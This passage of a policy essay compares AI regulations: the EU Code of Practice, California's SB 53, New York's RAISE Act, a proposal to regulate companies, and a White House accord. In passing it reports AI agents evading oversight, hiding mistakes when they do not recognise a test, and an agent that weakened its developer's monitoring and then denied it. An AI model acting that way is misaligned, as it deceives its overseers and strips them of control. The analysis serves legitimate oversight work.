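1. It identifies the risks. Four are mandatory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. The provider must also look for others that the model's abilities suggest.
2. It tests the model in ways that bring out what it can do, including with tools attached. Independent outside evaluators play a key part.
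3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is too high, it must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and assess it again.
4. It sends the AI Office a model report that explains the tests and the decision, normally by the time the model goes on the market.
5. It keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

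The third step differs most from drug approval, because the company itself decides whether its model is safe enough. The AI Office reads the report but doesn't sign off on the release. It can later demand information, test the model and order the company to restrict or withdraw it.

#### Agent dangers, product remedies

The code describes agents better than the rest of the AI Act does. Faroldi lists the abilities that the code treats as sources of systemic risk, including a model's ability to act autonomously, evade human oversight, plan over long periods, copy or improve itself, and reason about the environment it runs in. The code also covers tendencies such as deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to legal duties. Gardhouse and colleagues add learning after release and collusion with other AI systems. However,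 Nannini and colleagues observe that the AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

Besides filtering, Faroldi criticises product-style remedies such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. These measures suit a system that answers a question and then stops. He argues that the next version of the code should require tests for harmful sequences of actions and audits of whether an agent's goals drift while it works.

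He is right about most of the remedies, but the testing rules already partly address his concern. Evaluators are supposed to examine a model as part of an agent that uses tools and pursues a goal over many steps, and Gardhouse and colleagues also find "emerging agent-level safeguards" among the measures expected under the code. A provider following the code could discover that its model hides mistakes during long tasks, provided the model doesn't recognise the test. It is much less clear what the provider should do then. Training the model to refuse requests would not fix the problem, because nobody asked it to hide anything.

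Some dangers are easier to remove from the model than from every product built on it. If a model repeats private data from its training, the developer can fix it once, so that thousands of products, such as insulin apps and hospital agents, don't each need a filter. But the developer can't foresee what the model will do with a particular hospital's tools. The Digital Omnibus therefore requires the original provider to cooperate when a customer gives a general system a high-risk purpose. The provider must share documentation and known weaknesses, and give technical access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk uses, even though it knows the most about the system.

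### California and New York

California first tried to regulate models in 2024 with a bill, SB 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of computing to train, and required their developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and relies mostly on disclosure. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on those whose annual revenue, including affiliates', exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours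 if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition treats models as both products and agents, although the legal duties fall on the company. It covers help with weapons, which is a product risk. It also covers a model that evades its developer's control, or that acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

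SB 53 addresses internal use more directly than any other law discussed here. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

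The threshold for reporting an incident is high, however. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach and the visa applications would probably not qualify. Deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agent that weakened the company's monitoring and then denied it might meet that definition, but OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did.

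New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The legislature's original text would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the closest any of these state laws came to setting a safety standard for the model itself, but it was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

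The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer with revenue of $50 billion could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion.

Congress may still override the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that, in exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year. These audits would be a stronger check than either state has now, but an AI safety group told Roll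 Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further than California and base the law's coverage on the company rather than the model. In their example, the law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI, which would exclude start-ups. Legislators can track company spending far more easily than training methods, and the list of companies changes more slowly than the list of models.

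Some of the dangers of frontier AI don't come from any one model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or a foreign government might steal the method behind the next model. A company might own a highly capable agent with no knowledge of how to make pathogens and a weaker model with a great deal of it. Each could pass its own test even if the two were dangerous together. A developer that used an unreleased model to trade on financial markets would create risks that depended on its staff and other software as much as on the model.

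Regulating the company also avoids the question of when a changed model becomes a new one, which device makers struggle with. A developer could report regularly on any major new ability or dangerous tendency it has found in anything it is training, storing or using. SB 53's summaries of internal use work much like this, but its public reports are still tied to the release of a new or substantially modified model.

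A law could instead apply only to models with proven dangerous properties, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would give companies a reason not to look for those properties. The law would not cover a developer that never tested its models for deception.

California's mixed trigger resembles what they call a sensible intermediate step, but its revenue test has a gap that their spending test would close. A laboratory that raised $2 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would have no revenue. It would therefore escape SB 53's heavier duties, including those on internal use, even though a company with no customers uses its models only internally.

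After choosing whom to regulate, a government must still decide what to require of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of requirements, from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants undergo, and take no position on where AI belongs. At the lighter end, the company writes its own safety plan and the state checks that the company follows it, so a careless company can comply fully by following a weak plan.

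### The White House Accord

The newest rules for developers are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed.

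The accord had no dates until the companies met the task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company has now agreed to do:

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| In-house team that watches over model safety | End of 2026 |
| Contract with an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Published plan and timetable for technical controls | End of 2026 |
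| The company's own minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Compliance review by an independent board committee (an aim, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

The White House says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That phrase describes the Medicare breach well and is not limited to models on sale.

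But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, before anyone had examined a model. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves. The accord could still matter if the auditors publish their findings, or if the government turns the promises into law, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports the White House is considering.

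The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who is covered | Binding? | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for systemic risk | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations or designated by the Commission | Yes | Unclear for a model that never reaches the market |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign | No, but it helps to show compliance | Risk assessment during development; report due at release |
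| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes | Covered by the framework and regular summaries |
| RAISE Act | Much as in California | From 1 January 2027 | Much as in California |
| June 2026 federal review | Developers that volunteer | No | Review comes before release, not before internal use |
| White House Accord | Six companies | No | Promised controls are not limited to released models |

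### Small developers and deployers

A large developer might try to escape a spending limit by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that this would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

They take more seriously the objection that the limit misses companies that really are small. A start-up with 40 employees could download a capable model that another company had made freely available, spend $5 million training it on virology papers, and stay far below $1 billion. If models some way behind the frontier become able to help make biological weapons, rules for a handful of rich companies won't contain the danger.

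They reply that such rules would still be necessary. New abilities tend to appear first in the most advanced models, so a government can learn from those models what is coming. They admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international agreement. They would rather spend heavily on defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. For instance, a company that sells synthetic DNA can check its orders for dangerous sequences without knowing what software the customer used.

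Rules about OpenAI's or Anthropic's spending also leave out deployers. For example, they don't determine whether a hospital may let its agent cancel blood tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of filling this gap with broad rules on use. They discuss a Texas bill under which a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. They also argue that customers can't detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

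That is a good reason to make the developer look for deception, but the hospital is still responsible for its own choices, such as which actions the agent may take without a doctor. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on use may be justified. A narrow rule for hospitals would avoid the problem with the Texas bill because it wouldn't apply to the small business and its job advertisement.
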